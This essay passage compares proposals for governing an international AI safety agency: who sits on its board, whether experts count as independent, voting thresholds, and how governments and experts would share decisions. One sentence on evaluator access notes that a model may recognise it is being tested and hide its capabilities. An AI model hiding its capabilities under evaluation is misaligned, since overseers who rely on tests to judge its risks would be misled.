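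*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, while national regulators would license companies. Members would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. The IAIO's board would include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical specialists and people from civil society. The plan does not specify how many seats each group would have or whether a developer's employee could fill a technical seat. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft.

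They suggested reserving places for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for states with the most advanced nuclear technology. They also discussed other ways to give powerful states more influence, such as weighting votes by economic output, in case those states would not otherwise join. If every country joined, this weighting would give the United States and China together roughly two fifths of the votes. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the two could block decisions together, but neither could do so alone.

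The paper gives another precedent, the Forest Stewardship Council, whose structure is meant to limit industry's influence. The council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI agency could similarly cap companies' share of the vote at a third, however many joined.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency with the same main tasks as the IAEA. It would grow out of AI safety institutes like Britain's and might eventually inspect data centres. Countries that failed to meet its standards could not buy the best chips. Belfield does not say who would govern the agency, but he considers which countries would join. He thinks a group of American allies without China is the most likely outcome, partly because the allies fear Chinese espionage. A board drawn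 from that group would agree more easily but could not send inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the main power to the safety institutes. An international network of institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes' directors hold fairly similar jobs, as do the banking supervisors on the Basel Committee, and that similarity is one reason the committee has succeeded. But the directors also work for governments, so the network would need a rule for cases where, for example, the British institute wanted to pause development of an American model and the American institute did not.

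The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative answered more of the questions in May 2025, although its subject was the UN's scientific panel, which only writes reports. It proposed a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts, with four working groups, each about the size of the committee. Only committee members would be barred from having direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, so at most 12 of the 75 to 100 experts would have such ties.

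| Plan | Who chooses the members | Who is eligible | What disqualifies a person | What the members decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues: standards organisation | Not stated | Governments, possibly other groups | Not stated | Safety standards, perhaps also compliance |
| Trager and colleagues: IAIO board | Not stated | States, technical specialists, civil society | Not stated | Standards, and which countries meet them |
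| Belfield: International AI Agency | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Standards, monitoring and sharing of benefits |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: expert committee | The UN Secretary-General proposes a list and the council approves it | Technical experts, after open nominations | Direct ties to industry or government | The draft of an annual report, which the council can amend |

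### The calls of 2026

The politicians who asked for an agency in 2026 were vaguer about who would govern it. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that the first signatories of September's Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI came from 20 countries. By late October, more than 30 leaders had joined.

The two sponsors leaned towards different homes for the agency. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred an IAEA-like body inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.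 It also reports that Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea, because he saw those groups as more focused than the UN.

Who founds the agency would largely determine who sits on its board. All the members of a UN agency would probably elect its board, with seats for each region. If the G7 founded the agency, the first board might consist of the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries, with no seat for China or any developing country. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, but it also includes Russia, which many other members might not want on a safety board.

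António Guterres welcomed the call and asked states to build on existing international bodies, according to Hindustan Times. In Barbados, he had asked for independent oversight. A board of government delegates would not provide that if he meant independence from governments as well as from companies.

Chinese institutions have made their own proposals. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a system centred on the UN, and notes that China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The report's contributors included employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the developer MiniMax, so Chinese companies have helped write proposals for their own oversight, as Microsoft has.

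Other people doubt that a worldwide agency should come first. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could punish developers under existing laws (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to act together, admitting AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release tests and independent audits (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

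A board drawn from these countries would have less reason to protect the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese. It would also have less power to make them hand over a model before release.

### A task force like the one for money laundering

Robert Trager, who led the work on the IAIO, published a new plan in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026 (Trager 2026). The plan's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

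The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself. It puts the countries that fail on a grey list or a black list, and banks then avoid customers in those countries. An AI body could work similarly. It might require its members to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to make developers accept outside evaluations, and to make sure that someone can stop AI systems that are building their own successors. It could read American law to find out whether companies must report accidents, so it would not need to send anyone to California to check.

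Under this plan, the participating governments adopt the standards together. If they copied the FATF fully, they would decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a rule. The FATF's 40 members also write standards for about 160 countries and territories that have no seat. Many poorer countries complained about having no seat when drug guidelines were written, before ICH admitted more members. Their complaint would be stronger if a listing could cut them off from chips and cloud computing.

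Trager believes such an organisation could start within months, and that China and the United States would probably join if their trading partners did. This is more realistic than waiting for a treaty. But the body would judge countries on their laws and regulators, and a country with an excellent law on testing can still have a regulator that approves a dangerous model. People who understand the tests would still have to judge the regulator's work.

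### An expert board with the power to stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board for people of this kind. In its scenario, the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The board would be made up of civilians, sit inside the project and have the power to stop it.

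Her cautionary example is the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the American president on nuclear energy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. The experts on her board would be full members with binding votes.

She took the method of appointment from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. The board has up to five members. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same political party, and by law all must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

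That board's powers are weak, and she did not copy them. The Department of Energy must give it access to the plants and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Congress would give the AGI board the authority to forbid training a model at a new scale, or using a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have.

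The board would vote at checkpoints, which might come before training, after the first stage of training, before the project's own researchers used the model, and before anyone gave it access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model was safe enough for the next step. If the team had no convincing case, work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

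A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as approving a new testing method. Letting a model pass a checkpoint, or resuming training after a pause, would take a supermajority. The narcotics board's two-thirds rule protects the country under suspicion, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's rule would make it harder to proceed with a model. If her board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, any two could block a model. This suits a step that nobody can undo, but two mistaken members could also delay a useful model for months.

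An international agency could adopt these voting rules almost unchanged. It could also use her emergency procedure, in which a junior staff member can halt a training run at once, longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board makes the final decision on whether to resume. At an agency, an inspector might call the first halt.

Appointment would be harder to copy, because the world has no president or senate. National science academies could draw up a list of candidates and the member states could elect people from it, much as the WHO proposes candidates for three seats on the narcotics board. A limit on members from one country could replace the limit on members from one party.

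The board's access to companies' secrets would cause more trouble. An American project can give security clearances to five Americans. But a board with Chinese, Indian and French members would ask both American and Chinese companies to show their most valuable secrets to foreigners.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to politicians. She admits that the two are hard to separate, because members who fear a rival may tolerate more risk without noticing. Members of an international board would fear different rivals.

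### Who counts as an expert

People broadly agree on what an expert in nuclear safety is, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that they agree much less on what an expert in AI risk is. In surveys, people who publish research on machine learning see less risk, and expect powerful AI later, than people who work directly on safety. Researchers at the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect it much sooner than academics do. In an informal poll at NeurIPS, the main annual machine learning conference, many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence".

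She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts. Most had not heard of basic concepts from the study of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with them strongly predicted how serious a respondent thought the risk was. A long list of publications therefore does not show that someone can assess a safety case. She would choose members for their specific knowledge of how people could lose control of AI or badly misuse it.

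Her criterion is sensible but not neutral. The survey's correlation has at least two explanations. People may become worried because they learn the arguments, or they may study them because they are already worried. Either way, a board chosen for its familiarity with these ideas would probably be more worried than the profession as a whole, and a company that lost a vote could accuse the founders of deciding the outcome when they chose the members. Appointing only famous researchers would invite the opposite accusation, since some of them might never have studied the danger they were supposed to judge.

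One remedy is to add people who have tested other dangerous technology. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests specialists from American defence agencies who evaluate new systems before the armed forces use them. They know how a test can mislead and have no professional stake in whether AI turns out to be dangerous. Candidates could also assess an old safety case as part of their application, which would show more about their judgement than their publications do.

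### How many of them are independent

An open letter from the summer of 2026 is the clearest recent sign of how much expertise is inside the AI companies. According to a column in Deseret News (2026), 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asked for slower development until people could be sure of controlling the models. Many of them presumably know little about catastrophic risk, so the total is not a count of possible board members, but the letter does show that some insiders want slower development. At least a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences of speaking openly, as would a board member who still worked for one of these companies.

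People who specialise in safety are much scarcer. In 2023, Ho and colleagues called them "very scarce" and worried that an international research project might do harm by drawing them away from the developers, where they were also needed.

The EU has filled a panel of 60 without current employees of AI developers, so a board of 15 is possible. Qualified candidates become scarce when founders add more conditions. Suppose 500 people in the world could properly assess a safety case for a new frontier model, and 350 of them work for developers. Of the other 150, 50 have grants or contracts from a developer, and another 40 left a developer within the past three years. Excluding both groups leaves 60. If 40 of these are American or British and no country may have more than two members, the agency has at most 24 candidates, 15 of whom would have to accept the job. These numbers are invented, but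 they illustrate why founders should decide which ties matter before banning them all.

Organisations that study AI safety from outside the companies are an obvious source of board members. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the staff of several, including METR and Redwood Research. But she notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned such organisations to evaluate their models, so these organisations depend on developers' cooperation, much as Apollo Research does. Their staff could reasonably serve if they gave up evaluation work for developers during their term, and perhaps for a period afterwards.

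The group of people designing these agencies is small too. Trager contributed to the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, the IAIO plan and the Oxford design before writing his article in Foreign Affairs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel, helped write the IAIO plan and co-led the World Internet Conference's report. Their experience is useful, but agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from people who had worked independently.

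Experts who are independent of the developers may also have too little information to judge a model's risks. Some of the worst dangers could arise during training or while a company is using a model internally, before any outsider has seen it. A model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so a short test by an outsider may miss what its developers have noticed over months. The September call asked for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, but nobody has agreed on how much access that requires.

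Trager and colleagues were wary of giving an international body access to the most advanced models, because they feared that its staff would learn how to build them and that the knowledge would spread, as people believe happened with some nuclear technology through the IAEA. Under their plan, the countries with the leading developers would inspect those companies themselves. This would protect secrets, but the independent specialists on the IAIO's board might set standards for models they had never examined.

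### Should governments decide?

All these plans need governments to enforce them. Under Trager's latest plan, the Netherlands could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines to a country on the list, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Their companies would lose money, and a government is more likely to accept that loss to enforce a rule it has voted on.

Governments may use their votes to protect their own developers or to slow down foreign ones. Trager and colleagues observed that the great powers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons made the IAEA easier to govern, and that their interests in AI diverge more. A country whose company is ahead will tend to oppose a pause, and a country that is behind may support one to catch up.

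An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that nuclear weapons were state programmes in identifiable places, whereas private companies develop AI. Belfield argues that AI is more visible than this suggests, because training the largest models takes huge data centres and many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies. Private ownership still matters for a board, because a governor who votes on a nuclear plant often represents the government that owns it, while one who votes on an AI model may be unable to promise that its developer will comply.

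The usual reply is that rival governments share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping dangerous models away from small groups. This argument works better for general rules than for single cases. If every country has to make its developers report serious accidents, the burden on each is similar and anyone can look up the law. But refusing to let a company release its best model hurts that company's country and helps competing countries. A government board is therefore safer for setting standards than for licensing models.

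Reserving seats is another risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries might see a board that guaranteed seats to today's leading AI countries in much the same way. Trager and colleagues would let the seats move as other countries advanced, but most of the IAEA's seats have hardly moved, even though they are supposed to.

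The United States, the leading country in AI, may not currently want a seat. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that American hostility to global AI governance will increase China's influence in international organisations, but that those organisations may matter less. It concludes that solving the hard problems of oversight will require both countries.

Government boards also tend to be slow. Many proposals, like the EU's AI Act, use the number of operations in a model's training to decide which rules apply. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some researchers would revise the limit as often as every couple of months, because better methods let developers get the same capabilities from less computing. One draft treaty has governments meet at least once a year to review the limit.

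Trager answers that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments can move fast when they all want the same thing, but they often disagree about AI.

### Should experts decide?

A board of independent experts could revise such a limit without waiting for instructions from 20 governments, and its members could assess a safety case themselves. But they would be choosing how much danger everyone else must accept. American nuclear regulation requires reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often meltdowns would happen, but they can't determine from their training that one in 10,000 years is acceptable and one in 1,000 is not.

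Governments could set the acceptable risk in advance and leave experts to decide whether each model meets it. This works reasonably well for reactors. For AI, Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no established way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and that specialists disagree enormously. If two members of a five-member board put the risk from a model at one in 100 and two others put it at one in a million, a limit of one in 10,000 will not settle whether the model is acceptable. The fifth member will decide, so the result will depend on who appointed that person.

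Better testing should narrow these disagreements, but Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Until they can, an expert board will often have to decide without good evidence, and those it rules against will have some reason to call the decision political. Like the narcotics board, it would also depend on governments to enforce an unpopular refusal.

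### Should both decide?

The Oxford design is meant to get the benefits of both. The experts write the annual report, and the council of 40 states then reviews it. A state that disagrees can add a footnote. Each amendment to the text needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if every state takes part, so no single government could delete a sentence. The council aims to approve the final report by consensus, but two thirds is enough.

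With two bodies, though, one may end up with all the power. If the council can easily overrule the experts, the experts are only advisers. If the council never overrules them, nobody who answers to the public has really made the decision, and each body can blame the other when something goes wrong. A second round of discussion also takes time, which matters if a company is waiting to release a model or a dangerous model is already in use.

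The voting rule can deal with much of this. Suppose an agency that licenses models copied the Oxford arrangement, and its experts refused to license the release of an American model. The refusal would stand unless 27 of the 40 states voted to overturn it within, say, 30 days. The United States would have to persuade 26 other governments, in public, that the experts were wrong. The founders could also require the council's consent, even for a model the experts have approved, before steps that nobody can undo, such as letting people download it.

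The voting rule would have to differ from the Oxford one, under which 14 states can block the whole report because it needs 27 votes to pass. Blocking the report does limited harm, since the working groups publish their own reports. But if each safety decision needed 27 votes, 14 states could keep a dangerous model on the market.

States could also influence the experts by choosing them. Under the Oxford design, the council approves the Secretary-General's list of experts, and governments that expected a strict committee could withhold approval until they were offered a milder one. Long, non-renewable terms would at least remove the pressure to seek reappointment. The founders could also let the old committee continue until the council approved a new one, so that states gained nothing from delay.

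The United States and China are both unlikely to accept that 27 other governments can approve a rival's model after the experts have refused it. Each might ask for a veto over such approvals. The agency's founders could safely grant this, because a veto would let each country uphold the experts' refusal of a model from the other's companies but would not help it overturn a refusal of a model from its own companies.
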